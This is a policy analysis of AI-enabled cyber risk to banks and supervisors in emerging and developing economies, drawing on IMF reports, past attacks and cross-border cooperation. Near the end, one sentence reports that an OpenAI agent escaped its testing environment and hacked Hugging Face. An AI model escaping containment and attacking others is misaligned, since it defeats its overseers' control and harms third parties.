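Very large losses are too rare to count directly, so the IMF's staff took the largest loss in each country in each year and fitted an extreme value distribution to them. Engineers use the same method to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The $2.2 billion is therefore the worst loss that might occur among all of a country's financial firms about once in ten years. Any particular bank is far less likely to lose that much, although a chart heading describes the matching all-industry figure of $2.5 billion as the risk to "a firm".

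These dollar amounts don't apply to a small EMDE, because $2.2 billion would be more than half of all bank deposits in the hypothetical country. The IMF left out countries with fewer than ten recorded losses a year, which excluded nearly all EMDEs. When it combined the results, it gave more weight to countries with larger maximum losses. It noted that the one-in-ten figure varies substantially from year to year.

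One result does hint that small countries may be worse off. Typical worst losses were higher in larger countries, but the most extreme losses seemed "somewhat contained" there, perhaps because major institutions were better prepared or better able to respond. If the same pattern held among smaller countries, they would usually lose less but be more exposed to extreme losses. However, the sample covered twelve rich countries and India, so it is weak evidence for Malawi.

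The IMF found no significant run caused by a cyberattack up to 2024. It did find that smaller US banks, meaning the bottom two thirds by deposits, lost deposits slowly after an attack. A year and a half later, their deposits were about 5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. These estimates may not hold in other countries. Federal insurance covers most American savers, so people with less protection might leave faster. But Americans can choose among thousands of banks, and customers in a country with only five may have nowhere better to go.

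The IMF's one example of a sudden withdrawal comes from Bulgaria, which it classed as an EMDE at the time. On 27 June 2014, customers of First Investment Bank withdrew 10 per cent of its retail deposits after false emails and social media rumours claimed that it was short of cash. Depositors were already nervous because the central bank had taken control of another large Bulgarian bank a week earlier. Starting the run did not require breaking into the bank's computers. AI makes it easy to write persuasive rumours in any language, and this case suggests they work best on people who already have a reason to believe them.

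To see how much a bank could withstand, the IMF used the liquidity coverage ratio. This is a bank's stock of cash and easily sold assets divided by the net amount it expects to pay out in 30 days of stress, and regulators require it to be at least 100 per cent. The IMF calculated the share of deposits that could leave before the ratio fell below that level:

tolerable outflow = (liquid assets − expected net outflow) ÷ (deposits × (1 − assumed withdrawal rate))

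The assumed withdrawal rate is the share of these deposits already counted in the expected net outflow. A hypothetical bank has $130 million of liquid assets, an expected net outflow of $100 million, and $400 million of deposits with an assumed withdrawal rate of 10 per cent. It can lose 8.3 per cent of its deposits (30 ÷ 360) before it breaches the rule, and it would then still have about $97 million in liquid assets. The 60 per cent of large banks that would fall below the requirement after a 25 per cent retail outflow would therefore have broken a safety rule, but would not necessarily have run out of money.

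The banks least able to withstand outflows also tended to have lower cybersecurity ratings. Separately, the IMF found that financial firms in EMDEs tended to have lower ratings than those in advanced economies. If the two patterns coincide, the EMDE banks that are easiest to break into may also be the least able to survive a run. The IMF did not test this, and the ratings come from a company that assesses security largely from outside the firms.

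### EMDE buffers in October 2026

In their summary of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026*, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that recent global shocks had reduced the buffers of emerging and developing economies, leaving them less able to absorb stress. They advised these countries to rebuild their buffers while borrowing conditions were still easy. The gap between these countries' borrowing rates and those of advanced economies was fairly narrow, so investors did not seem to share the concern.

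The summary doesn't define "buffers". In an IMF news item on the previous report, in April, Tobias Adrian said that strong institutions, adequate foreign exchange buffers and sustainable government budgets make emerging markets less vulnerable. He was talking about financial stress in general. In the imagined attack, the country would need foreign exchange if depositors wanted dollars, and room in its budget if a bank needed new capital. If earlier shocks had cut the country's reserves from $800 million to $500 million, the same $200 million outflow would take 40 per cent of them instead of 25 per cent.

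Vamvakidis and Wu discussed cyberattacks as one of three growing risks, alongside a fall in AI-related assets and a rise in government bond yields, and discussed EMDE buffers later, among the weaknesses of the financial system. They said in general terms that such weaknesses could determine how damaging any of the three risks would be. Geng and Liu (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a report by China's state news agency, gave the same general argument that the risks might not threaten stability alone but could become systemic if existing vulnerabilities amplified them. Neither article mentions a cyberattack on an EMDE with depleted reserves, but the link follows from the IMF's reasoning.

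### Bangladesh in 2016 and Lesotho in 2023

In February 2016, thieves stole login credentials from Bangladesh's central bank and used them to order payments from its reserve account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders, widely reported to total $951 million, went through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. According to the IMF, the New York Fed blocked about $850 million of them, but roughly $101 million left the account, and $81 million of that disappeared through casinos. The other $20 million went to Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh recovered it.

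The theft took money directly from the reserves, which a central bank would need in the later stages of a crisis, but it didn't stop payments inside Bangladesh or start a run. Bangladesh had about $28 billion in reserves at the time, so the $81 million stolen was 0.3 per cent of the total, and even the full $951 million that the thieves requested would have been only 3.4 per cent. Thieves don't ask for less when the country is smaller, though they can't take more than the account holds. A central bank with $800 million in reserves would have lost all of it if its correspondent had paid the same orders.

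Lesotho's case is closer to the imagined attack. In December 2023, a cyberattack disrupted the Central Bank of Lesotho's national payment system, and local banks could not make transfers to one another. The IMF describes the attack in one sentence and does not give the length of the outage, the method or the cost. It mentions no run, emergency lending or rescue, so judging by its account, the trouble ended at the second stage. Lesotho has several of the features that soften such an attack. It has only four commercial banks, three of them owned by South African groups that could have lent to them, and many people use cash.

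AI played no known part in either attack. The Bangladesh thieves used stolen credentials, years before any AI model could have planned such a theft, and nothing in the IMF's account of Lesotho suggests that the attackers there used AI. Both cases show that criminals could reach a poor country's central bank without AI. AI might make such attacks more common, but these two cases don't show that it has.

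The IMF's 2024 account also offers more support than its May 2026 warning for the idea that attackers seek out weaker defences. Only a handful of attacks a year used fraudulent SWIFT messages, but the IMF said many of them targeted banks in emerging and developing economies. One victim was Banco de Chile, which lost $10 million in May 2018 to a fraudulent transfer hidden by an attack on 9,000 computers and 500 servers. The bank suspended operations at 400 branches for two weeks, but Chile's banking system survived.

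### How trouble crosses a border

A bank in Lesotho that needs to pay a supplier in dollars usually does so through an account at a larger bank abroad, known as its correspondent. A thief can use the same route to get money out of the country, as the New York Fed's part in the Bangladesh case shows. If the correspondent suspects that an attacker is issuing the payment orders, it can protect itself by not accepting any more until the bank proves that its systems are clean.

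Disconnecting a small country protects the rest of the world, but importers there can't pay for fuel or medicine and families can't receive money from relatives abroad, while the correspondent bank loses very little business. India's payments operator made the same trade-off domestically when it cut off C-Edge and its client banks in 2024. A country with only one or two correspondent banks may have no other way to send payments. A temporary suspension could become permanent if foreign banks decided that the country's security was too weak to justify the risk. Adrian and colleagues raised a similar concern when they warned that AI-enabled cyber risk could become a new cause of fragmentation in global finance.

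SWIFT connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries, so a loss of trust in its messages would spread much further than the failure of one correspondent. After the Bangladesh theft, it introduced security controls for its users. The 2024 version contains 32, of which 25 are mandatory. The IMF found that attacks through SWIFT had been less successful since 2019 and took this as a sign that the controls worked. That seems likely, though some thieves may also have moved to cryptocurrency exchanges, where the IMF reported an increase in attacks over the same years. If the controls did work, they are an encouraging precedent for poorer countries, because a shared network can set a minimum standard for its users in all of them at once.

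Shared technology suppliers are more likely to spread disruption to small countries than from them. The IMF calculated that more than half of the technology suppliers to the world's most systemically important banks serve at least two of them, and that roughly 50 to 60 per cent of suppliers to major financial firms work across borders. If an American cloud provider fails, a bank in Nairobi has less influence than one in London over when its service is restored. A failure at the Nairobi bank would rarely take down the provider, because an attacker would have to use the bank's access to break into the provider's own systems, and providers design their services to prevent that.

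A cyberattack could squeeze an EMDE financially without touching its banks, because loss of confidence can spread without a technical connection. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that a disruption at a "critical node" could grow into a wider confidence shock. A major clearing house or a global bank fits that description much better than Lesotho's payment system. The worst damage can still occur elsewhere, because nervous investors tend to sell riskier assets first. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) noted that countries dependent on risk-sensitive foreign investors face tighter financial conditions during global market stress.

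### Small economies and the wider system

No known cyberattack on a bank or payment system in a small economy has threatened the global financial system. The IMF had found no systemic cyber incident anywhere by 2024, and neither the May warning nor the June Note cites one since. The direct financial effect of such an attack on the rest of the world would be tiny. Lesotho, for example, produces about $2 billion a year, roughly 0.002 per cent of world output, so foreign banks could write off all their loans there without much difficulty.

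Ordinary financial crises show that trouble in a small economy can still spread abroad. Thailand produced well under 1 per cent of world output when it devalued its currency in July 1997, yet within months Indonesia and South Korea also needed IMF loans. Their direct exposure to Thailand was only part of the reason. Investors also reassessed countries with similar weaknesses, such as large short-term debts in dollars, and withdrew their money.

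Shared software could give a cyberattack a similar effect. The closest example is NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017 through an infected update to a Ukrainian accounting program little known elsewhere. The IMF cites it as a case of damage crossing borders. The infection spread from multinationals' Ukrainian offices through their wider networks, and victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The attack caused billions of dollars of damage but did not endanger the world's banks.

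In November 2023, ransomware hit the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and temporarily disrupted trading in US government bonds. The attack had wider effects because of the firm's role in the bond market. It is not an example from a small economy, however, since China's economy is large and the affected unit was in the United States.

These cases give more support to a narrow concern about shared technology than to the idea that a payment failure in a small, poor country would bring down banks elsewhere through unpaid debts, which they support only weakly. Shared technology is also the better argument for richer countries to help pay for defences abroad. If attackers used AI to find a flaw in settlement software that twenty central banks run, the first victim might be the bank with the weakest monitoring. The other nineteen would have good reason to worry, even if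 none of them had lent that bank's country any money.

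## Short-staffed supervisors and the IMF's capacity support

If twenty central banks run the same flawed settlement software, the supervisor in each country has to know that, ask whether the operator has fixed it, and insist on a fix if it hasn't. Adrian and colleagues named limited supervisory capacity as one reason EMDEs may be more exposed.

*Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* (Gaidosch, Islam and colleagues, 2026), an IMF paper, describes the work in detail and draws on its authors' missions to member countries. Two of those authors, Tamas Gaidosch and Rangachary Ravikumar, also co-wrote the June Note.

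### What a cyber supervisor does

A cyber supervisor writes rules, such as a requirement that banks test their backups, and then checks that banks follow them. Supervisors do much of this checking at a desk, where they collect incident reports, audit results and supplier lists and look for signs of trouble. Examiners also visit banks, question the staff and check samples. If a bank claims to install critical patches within 30 days, they can pick 20 servers and check whether it did.

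Supervisors normally require a bank to hire testers to try to break into its systems, rather than doing so themselves. They then read the results and press the bank to fix any weaknesses. They also need a map of which banks depend on which suppliers, and they run exercises in which banks and officials rehearse a crisis.

A staff shortage probably hinders supervisors least in writing rules, because they can adapt another country's. Gaidosch and colleagues found that many EMDEs now have strong rules but lack the people and expertise to check that banks follow them.

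Suppose, using invented figures, that an authority has two cyber examiners for 25 banks. Each examiner works 44 weeks a year and spends half of that time on inspections, and each inspection takes both of them six weeks. If they inspect the three largest banks every year, they have four weeks left, enough for two more inspections every three years. At that rate, they would need 33 years to inspect the other 22 banks. If one examiner resigns, the other has nobody to debate difficult judgements with, which is why Gaidosch and colleagues want at least two people on this work even in small countries.

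An authority in this position can shorten its inspections, or review one subject, such as patching, at all 25 banks at once. Other failures are harder to see. A bank may pay for a break-in test every year and send the results to a supervisor who has no time to read them. A supplier list goes out of date unless someone asks for a new one, and few outsiders will notice if the authority postpones an exercise.

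More money would not solve all of this. Some authorities have approved posts they can't fill, and those that train their own specialists may struggle to keep them. As a stopgap, they borrow people from the central bank's technology or payments departments, or use outside auditors. Borrowed staff know the technology, but they may run the payment system that a supervisor should question.

### The survey of 74 countries

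In its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF wrote that only 47 per cent of the EMDEs it surveyed had a national and financial-sector cybersecurity strategy, and that about half had dedicated cybersecurity rules. It dated the survey to 2021, but these figures come from a second round in 2023. *Strengthening Cybersecurity* (Ravikumar, 2025) reports that the IMF sent its questions to authorities in 90 countries it had invited to its annual cybersecurity workshop, most of them low- or lower-middle-income. The IMF received 53 replies in 2021 and 74 in 2023, with 32 countries replying both times.

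The 47 per cent figure combines the answers to two questions. According to Ravikumar, 47 per cent of countries had a national strategy and 47 per cent had one for the financial sector. These may not be the same countries, so the share with both may be lower.

Comparing the two rounds can also mislead, because different countries replied. The share of countries with dedicated rules fell from 55 to 51 per cent, but among the 32 that answered both times it rose from 63 to 69 per cent. Only 16 of the 42 countries that answered for the first time in 2023 had such rules, which lowered the overall share. The overall share with national strategies rose from 43 to 47 per cent, but the number among the 32 did not change.

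Supervisors were less prepared to enforce rules than to issue them. In 2023, 46 per cent of the authorities had a specialist cyber unit, 24 per cent relied on their technology department, and 30 per cent handled the work ad hoc. More than a quarter did not inspect banks for cyber risk. The IMF reported that 72 per cent required regular tests and exercises, but Ravikumar's figures show that 32 per cent of all respondents required them without any guidance on what to cover. Only 22 per cent actively managed the testing.

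A third of the authorities learned about new threats mainly through uncoordinated research by individual employees. Nearly all used free webinars and online courses for training. This is reasonable as part of a plan, but 45 per cent had no training plan.

Ravikumar also combined 15 of the 42 questions into a preparedness index that runs from 0 to 5. Five questions that he considered fundamental carry 10 per cent of the weight each, and the other ten carry 5 per cent each:

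index = 0.10 × (sum of the five fundamental scores) + 0.05 × (sum of the other ten scores)

A country with full marks on the five fundamental questions and zero on everything else would score 2.5, so a country with a middling score can still have large gaps. The average rose from 2.8 to 3.0 between the two rounds, and from 2.9 to 3.3 among countries that replied to both. Half the countries scored below 3 in 2023, and more than a fifth scored below 2. Africa and Asia had the lowest regional averages, and the poorest countries scored worst.

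These are the authorities' own answers. The IMF asked for no supporting documents and told them to answer every question as best they could, even when unsure. An authority that had published rules but never enforced them could truthfully report that it had rules.

The survey can't show how far EMDEs lag behind advanced economies, because the IMF surveyed only EMDEs. Its 2024 report offers some indirect evidence. It described a score of 5 as comparable to the level of the United States, and it used other indices to show that EMDEs' laws on cybercrime and data protection lagged behind those of richer countries. Firms in countries with weaker laws were also more likely to suffer a cyber incident. But that result covers firms in many industries and is based on legislation, which is only loosely related to whether anyone inspects the banks. Gaidosch and colleagues call it a "hypothesis" that strong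 requirements and diligent enforcement make a financial system more resilient.

IMF papers published in 2025 and 2026 still use the 2023 answers, which authorities gave more than two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The more recent impressions of Gaidosch and colleagues are no more encouraging. They wrote that most of the EMDEs they had worked with had no framework for reporting cyber incidents, had not yet run a simulation exercise and were still trying to build a specialist unit. Countries that ask for help may be weaker than others, or may simply take the problem more seriously.

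### Can AI replace the missing staff?

Software that sorts incident reports and compares banks' answers could save a small team a lot of time. Gaidosch and colleagues expected such technology to reduce the need for staff "to some extent". But *From data to inference*, a World Bank blog post on AI in central banks, cites a separate World Bank report on AI in financial supervision, which found that supervisors in EMDEs see data privacy, security and cybersecurity as key obstacles to adopting AI. An authority that wants AI because it has too few security specialists may therefore need more of them before it can use AI safely.

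The World Bank was mainly concerned with what central banks can work out about people using AI. Brazil's central bank, for example, can see every payment made through Pix, and could use a model to infer things from those payments that aren't directly recorded. The World Bank wanted central banks to keep an inventory of their AI tools, have people review the tools' output, and restrict how departments share and reuse data, all of which take staff time.

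Cyber supervisors could avoid much of the privacy problem by starting with documents that contain little personal data, such as supplier lists and penetration test results. But a record of the unfixed security flaws at every bank in the country would be valuable to attackers, so the authority would have to protect it at least as carefully as it expects banks to protect their own systems.

### The June Note's advice to EMDEs

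Adrian and colleagues made seven recommendations to all authorities, then gave two paragraphs of advice for EMDEs. The verbs in the seven recommendations, "update", "strengthen", "enhance" and "expand", mostly imply that an authority already has something to improve. Ravikumar's figures suggest how often that was true in the surveyed EMDEs.

| What Adrian and colleagues ask of all authorities | What the surveyed EMDEs had in 2023 |
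|---|---|
| Include AI-enabled attacks in the monitoring of financial stability | 39% analysed data on the frequency and cost of attacks |
| Extend the oversight of suppliers, especially cloud and AI companies | 49% had the power to inspect suppliers; 28% had no information on banks' move to the cloud |
| Coordinate with energy, telecommunications and other sectors | About two thirds had a national computer emergency response team |
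| Add effects such as funding stress to cyber exercises | 27% included cyber risk in their stress tests |
| Standardise the reports that firms make after an incident | 49% had a dedicated reporting regime |
| Coordinate AI governance internationally | 51% had arrangements to share information with foreign financial authorities |
| Give supervisors and firms enough money, staff and skills | 46% had a specialist cyber unit |

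Two headings in the June Note are confusing. The fifth recommendation appears under "AI-Specific Disclosure and Transparency Standards" but is mostly about reporting ordinary cyber incidents. The seventh, "Establish Frontier AI Monitoring Capacity", calls for adequate budgets and staffing and hardly mentions monitoring AI models.

Adrian and colleagues' first priority for EMDEs was the ability to assess suppliers and system-wide risk. They wanted supervisors to gain expertise, get reliable information about current threats, and collect better data on how banks depend on other sectors and countries. They expected this to require technical assistance, closer work with international standard-setters, and partnerships with private companies. They also wanted rules that a small authority could apply with its existing staff, provided it still found and dealt with the most serious vulnerabilities.

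In the other paragraph, Adrian and colleagues advised authorities to focus on the vendors behind payment and settlement systems. Because computing power is scarce in EMDEs, they wanted authorities to use it first to scan these vendors' code with advanced AI models. The seven recommendations have no clear counterpart to this advice or to the call for rules scaled to an authority's resources.

Computing power may be less of a constraint than it appears, because repairing flaws takes far more work than scanning for them. An authority that can buy access to a model will probably run short of programmers before it runs short of computing power, which is another reason to start with payment vendors.

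The authority also has to know who those vendors are. Only 8 per cent of the surveyed countries had a map of the main technologies and connections in their financial system, and 60 per cent said they lacked the information to draw one. A small country could start without special software. Its supervisor could ask each of five banks to list its ten most important suppliers, which would give 50 entries, and a supplier named by four of the five banks would be an obvious one to examine. These lists wouldn't show the suppliers' own suppliers, and CloudSEK traced the C-Edge attack to a company of that kind.

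Adrian and colleagues did not rank their recommendations or give costs or deadlines for them. An authority with two examiners would have to decide for itself whether to spend next month on threat intelligence, supplier data or a vendor's code. One reason to start with supplier data is that it would help with the other two, since an authority that knows what software its banks use can ignore warnings about other software.

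### The five pillars of good practice

Gaidosch and colleagues gave more practical guidance in January 2026. Adrian and colleagues summarised it as five pillars of good regulatory practice:

- One framework for technology and cyber risk. Many countries have separate rules for ordinary computer failures and for attacks, although the same measures often protect against both. Banks should replace software before its maker stops supporting it, install patches according to how critical they are, and practise restoring their systems from backups.
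- Clear governance. Directors need enough experience to understand the risks, and the cybersecurity budget should be independent of the general technology budget. Internal auditors should report serious problems to the board promptly.
- Testing and oversight of suppliers. A bank remains responsible for work that it outsources, and its contracts should let the supervisor audit the supplier.
- Good supervision. Gaidosch and colleagues thought that the supervisor's presence and thoroughness probably did more than any other supervisory approach to improve banks' security. They recommended frequent, inquisitive contact and persistent follow-up.
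- Resilience across the whole sector. Authorities should rehearse a crisis together with the banks and pay special attention to payment and settlement systems.

Hardly any of this is specific to AI, which is consistent with the autumn attacks, where criminals exploited familiar weaknesses faster. However, rules that let a bank take months to install a critical patch would now need tightening.

The fourth pillar is the hardest for a short-staffed authority because it can't copy this work from another country, as it could a model regulation. It needs enough staff to keep in frequent contact with 25 banks.

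It is hard to decide how detailed the rules should be. Gaidosch and colleagues generally preferred principles, such as "patch in good time", to detailed instructions, which quickly go out of date as technology changes. But an examiner needs experience to judge what counts as good time at a particular bank. A fixed limit, like the 24 hours that India's CERT-In set for critical patches, is much easier to check, though it may be unrealistic for a small bank and dangerous if it leaves no time for testing. Gaidosch and colleagues accepted that more prescriptive rules can suit less developed financial systems, but authorities there may lack the staff to keep such rules up to date.

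They also recommended proportionality, which means expecting more of large, complex institutions than of small ones. The largest banks might hire an independent, globally recognised firm to test their defences every year, while a small bank could test less often and more narrowly. Ravikumar warned that the elaborate tests now common in Europe are expensive and require a minimum level of skill from both supervisors and banks. He said EMDEs such as Ghana, India, Nigeria and the Philippines typically use simpler vulnerability scans and break-in tests.

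Proportionality works poorly when a bank's size is a poor guide to its importance. C-Edge's client banks were small, but they all lost access to payments at the same time. An authority that scaled its attention to each bank's balance sheet would have given each of them little scrutiny. Gaidosch and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that in a connected system "security is as strong as its weakest link". Supplier data would again help an authority decide where to make exceptions.

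### From a request to a follow-up visit

IMF assistance begins when a central bank or supervisor formally asks for it. IMF staff first discuss the authority's existing rules, staffing and goals with it. If the authority has rules for banks but receives no reports when an attacker gets into one, staff might find at this scoping stage that banks don't know which incidents they have to report, or that nobody at the authority is responsible for reading the reports.

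Once the two sides agree on the scope, an IMF team works with the officials in person. It might help them draft a reporting form, train examiners or join an inspection at a commercial bank. The team then sends a report with findings and recommendations, which the authority carries out over time. Gaidosch and colleagues described this as a long-term engagement, since an authority that gets help with a reporting form this year may need help with inspections next year and a crisis exercise the year after.

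The IMF has also put together a toolbox for supervisors. It includes a model regulation, a method and software tool for assessing a bank against that regulation, a guide for examiners, and a list of documents to request before an inspection. An authority with no specialist can start from these instead of writing its own. The IMF also runs an online course and regional workshops.

Separately, the Financial Sector Assessment Program has examined countries' financial systems and the authorities that oversee them since 1999. Countries whose financial sectors the IMF considers systemically important must take part, normally every five years, and others can volunteer. The IMF began piloting separate assessments of cyber supervision in 2019, with Norway and South Africa as the pilots.

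IMF staff use these assessments in technical assistance mainly to learn what works in other countries. A country can also use the findings about its own weaknesses to decide what help to request. According to the IMF's 2024 report, assessors had often found gaps in strategy and coordination, boards that knew too little about cybersecurity, and poor oversight of suppliers.

Few poorer countries get such a thorough examination. Gaidosch and colleagues listed 16 assessments with in-depth cyber coverage between 2020 and 2025, and only four were of EMDEs: India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye. A newer assessment, the IMF's *Portugal* (2026), also covers an advanced economy. Gaidosch and colleagues acknowledged that practices from advanced and large emerging economies can be hard to transfer to countries with less data and fewer skilled people. A small African central bank with two people for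 this work may be learning from assessments of authorities with whole departments for it.

### How much help countries get

The IMF carried out 108 technical assistance missions on cyber risk in EMDEs over four years, according to Gaidosch and colleagues. They also gave a regional breakdown of cyber missions for 2022 to 2024:

| Region or place | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
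| Africa | 8 | 14 | 18 | 40 |
| Western Hemisphere | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Middle East and Central Asia | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Asia and Pacific | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| IMF headquarters | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Europe | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 21 | 31 | 34 | 86 |

Africa received nearly half of the missions, which fits its low preparedness scores. Asia also scored low but received far fewer. The survey's "Asia" seems to include some countries that the mission records place under the Middle East and Central Asia, but even together those two regions received only a fifth of the missions.

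One reason may be that the IMF provides support on request. An authority has to know it needs help, prepare a request and free its staff to work with the IMF team. If it has two cyber examiners, even a short mission takes them away from examining banks. The weakest authorities may therefore ask least often, although Africa's large share suggests this is not a general rule.

The IMF also runs few missions relative to the number of countries. At the 2024 rate of 34 a year, it would need about four and a half years to visit each of the 154 EMDEs once. Some of them, such as China, hardly need a visit. But the IMF returns to some authorities, so its 108 missions probably reached fewer than 108 countries. The count doesn't show how many countries they reached, how long the teams stayed or what the missions cost.

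It also doesn't show whether they worked. The average score on the preparedness index rose by 0.4 points among countries that replied twice, a rough sign that supervisors are improving. But Ravikumar broke the results down by region, income and political fragility, not by whether countries had received IMF assistance. Some countries would have improved without it, and every part of the index is self-reported.

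A better test would follow countries that asked for help and received it at different times. If incident reporting improved or inspections increased soon after each mission, and not before, the missions would be a likely cause. The IMF could collect much of this information on its return visits. It would still need to find out whether banks became safer, which is harder because better reporting usually raises the number of recorded incidents.

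As with the May warning, the people making the case for more assistance are the ones who supply it. Gaidosch and colleagues have carried out many of the missions, and Ravikumar concluded from the survey that the gaps showed the need for the IMF "to play a proactive role". This is a good reason to want an evaluation by someone else, though their account of staff shortages may still be right, and their visits have given them knowledge that few outsiders have.

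### Who pays

Tobias Adrian, who directs the IMF department that supplies the cyber assistance, thanked donor partners, among others, in the preface to an annual IMF report on capacity development. Dependence on donors is a weakness when aid is falling. The IMF's *Managing Shocks and Transformations* (2026), the managing director's policy agenda for the April meetings, noted that traditional donor assistance was declining, which was adding to the pressure on low-income countries' budgets.

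Falling aid could therefore hurt supervisors, because governments that receive less of it have less to spend on hiring specialists, and the IMF may have less to spend on training them. In April the IMF said it was trying to reduce the risks of relying on outside finance and to diversify its funding. It was also studying a "Stabilization Mechanism" for capacity development but had not yet decided how to design or fund it.

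The IMF's Executive Board has approved a budget for the financial years 2027 to 2029, the first of which began on 1 May 2026, six days before the May warning called for expanded capacity development. The budget has to cover all the IMF's work, so its approval is not evidence that cyber supervisors will get more help. In the six months before the April meetings, the IMF delivered capacity development to 158 countries on subjects that included public finances, statistics and legal frameworks. The IMF could increase cyber missions by moving staff from those subjects, but finance ministries might then lose advisers on tax or debt.

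If funding stays tight, the toolbox and the online course are the easiest to expand, because one more country can use them at little extra cost. In-person help with inspections costs much more, and according to Gaidosch and colleagues, many EMDEs are weakest at checking that banks obey the rules.

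## Information sharing and cooperation across borders

Governments fund the IMF's training and advice with money they could spend on their own defences. The IMF's reason for spending it abroad is that financial systems are connected, so each country's security depends partly on how well others defend themselves. Its other two requests in May, for closer coordination and more information sharing, are based on the same reasoning.

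### Why a rich country might pay

A bank with poor security bears its own losses but not the losses that intruders cause elsewhere after getting in through its systems, so it tends to spend too little on defence. Adrian and colleagues gave this gap between private and public interests as a reason for governments to intervene. Governments have the same problem with one another, because each country bears its own losses but not those that its weak defences cause abroad.

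Suppose a poor country could strengthen its defences for $10 million a year. Whether anyone should pay depends on how much loss this would prevent, and where. (The figures are invented.)

| Invented case | Losses prevented at home | Losses prevented abroad | Total | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks spread and the money is well spent | $6 million | $8 million | $14 million | Yes |
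| Attacks hardly spread | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million | No |
| Attacks spread but half the money is wasted | $3 million | $4 million | $7 million | No |

Suppose attacks spread across borders, and a poor country could spend $10 million on defences that would save it $6 million and save other countries $8 million. The world as a whole would gain, but the poor country won't act alone because it would spend more than it saves. If foreign governments contribute $5 million, the poor country pays only the other $5 million, and both sides save more than they spend. The same is true of any contribution between $4 million and $8 million, so foreign governments have reason to help even if they care only about themselves.

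Cooperation can also fail because each country would prefer to let the others pay. If 20 countries share the $8 million of savings equally, each saves $400,000, so none would pay $4 million alone. An organisation with nearly every country as a member, like the IMF, can ask them all to contribute at once.

The argument fails if very little of the loss falls abroad. The IMF reported no effect on other countries from the attack on Lesotho's payment system, but NotPetya spread around the world from a Ukrainian accounting program. The argument also fails if the money does little good, and nobody has measured how much safer the IMF's missions make banks. Attacks through SWIFT's network became less successful after it introduced security controls, which is a more hopeful sign.

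### Self-interest or fairness

A different argument is that richer countries owe this help. EMDE banks face a danger from AI models that foreign companies built, and most EMDE governments had no say in how those companies released the models. On this view, richer countries would owe the help even if an attack on Lesotho cost no one else money.

Who gets help depends on whether donors act from self-interest or fairness. A self-interested donor would start with organisations whose cyber incidents could spread to it, such as an Indian or Brazilian software supplier with clients abroad. It might do nothing for Lesotho, because foreign banks can protect themselves more cheaply by refusing the country's payment orders until an incident is over. A donor who cared about fairness would help Lesotho among the first, partly because being cut off would hurt it so much.

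The IMF appeals to countries' self-interest to argue for cooperation. In May it called its three requests critical to preserving global financial stability. Adrian and colleagues wanted closer coordination "so that resilience does not depend on the weakest-link jurisdiction". Their phrase "global security divide" suggests unfairness, but they warned mainly that the divide could fragment world finance. An appeal to self-interest would probably persuade a finance minister more than an appeal to fairness, but it does little for a country too small to endanger others.

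The image of a weakest link exaggerates how much countries depend on one another. In a chain, strengthening any link but the weakest achieves nothing. But a thief who breaks into Lesotho's central bank can't alter the accounts in Frankfurt, and Frankfurt's own defences still count. A weak bank can at most offer a way in, as Bangladesh's central bank did when thieves used its credentials to order payments of Bangladesh's own money from New York.

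Adrian and colleagues wrote about the weakest link in rules for AI, including disclosure, accountability and basic safeguards, not in banks' defences. In that sense, the weakest link could be a rich country that lets its AI companies take too many risks. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (2026). Better security at banks in Dhaka would not have prevented that attack.

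Shared software is still the better reason for rich countries to help, because every central bank that runs the same program benefits if the first victim detects the attack and reports it quickly. A self-interested donor should therefore be more willing to fund detection and reporting in poor countries than to fund those countries' other defences.

### From an attacked bank to a supervisor abroad

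In the simplest case, technicians at a bank notice an odd transfer and collect traces of the intruders, such as the internet address they used and a digital fingerprint of their program. The bank reports the attack to its supervisor. The supervisor removes the bank's name from the report and sends it to the national computer emergency response team and to supervisors abroad, who alert the banks they oversee. Those banks can then search for the same traces and fix the same weakness.

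Banks often don't share warnings about cyberattacks they have suffered, because if the news gets out, customers may withdraw their money or sue, and the supervisor may impose a fine. A bank's lawyers may advise it to reveal as little as possible until it knows exactly what happened, and by then the attackers may have switched to different internet addresses and malware.

A supervisor that receives a cyber incident report may not be able to share it with foreign authorities. In the IMF's 2023 survey, only about half the emerging market and developing economies had a dedicated regime for reporting incidents, and about half had arrangements to share information with foreign financial authorities. If the two were unrelated, about a quarter of these countries would have both.

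Legal problems also stop warnings from crossing borders in richer countries. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed authorities for a 2023 report (reproduced in Better Regulation, 2023) and found two main obstacles to sharing information across borders and sectors. Some authorities lacked the laws or agreements they needed to share information about an incident, and some worried about how the recipient would treat confidential details. That worry is reasonable, because a supervisor that describes an unrepaired flaw in its payment system to a foreign government also reveals how to attack that system.

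Different forms and definitions cause further delay. The FSB (2023) noted that "meaningful differences" in reporting requirements had emerged over the previous decade. One country might classify incidents by the number of customers affected and another by the length of the outage, so an official receiving reports from both must work out whether they describe the same kind of event.

Some countries have few foreign contacts with whom to exchange warnings. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and reaches about 70 others through six regional groups. Nearly 100 of the IMF's 191 members are in neither the FSB nor a regional group. The FSB coordinates policy and doesn't run an alert service, but officials who attend its meetings know whom to call in other countries.

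A warning also has to arrive in time. Imagine that attackers use one flaw against 200 banks in different countries:

| Warning reaches every bank after | Banks not yet attacked, at 20 attacks a day | Banks not yet attacked, at 100 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 180 | 100 |
| 2 days | 160 | 0 |
| 8 days | 40 | 0 |

A warning that takes two days can still protect four fifths of the banks at 20 attacks a day, but none of them at 100 a day. If AI speeds up attacks as much as the IMF expects, a system in which officials write to one another will often be too slow to stop the first wave. A late warning is still useful to a bank that doesn't know it has an intruder in its network.

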